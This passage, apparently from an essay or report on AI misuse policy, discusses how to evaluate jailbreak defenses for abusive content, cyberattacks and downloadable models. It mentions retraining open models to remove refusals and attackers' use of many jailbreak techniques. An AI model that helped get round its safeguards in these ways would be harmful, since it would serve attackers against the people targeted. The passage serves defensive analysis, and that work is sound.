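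For common and limited harms, such as abusive messages, a more suitable standard is closer to an average, namely the share of real attempts that succeed, including those that use jailbreaks copied from the internet. A static test can estimate this share if the testers keep adding attacks that people are currently using. Because each successful attack does limited damage, even a small rise in false refusals may do more harm than the defense prevents.

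Cyberattacks fall in between. Attackers range from beginners to professionals, much of what they ask for is also routine work for defenders, and other tools often provide the same help. The most useful criterion is therefore how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. Bans can also interrupt a long operation. But developers shouldn't assume that unskilled attackers will attempt only simple things. Among the accounts Anthropic banned, the least skilled used about 16 distinct attack techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

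All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. Once people can download it, the developer can't close users' accounts or repair a filter on their machines, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Making jailbreaks harder then helps less, because an attacker who succeeds once can use the same copy indefinitely.
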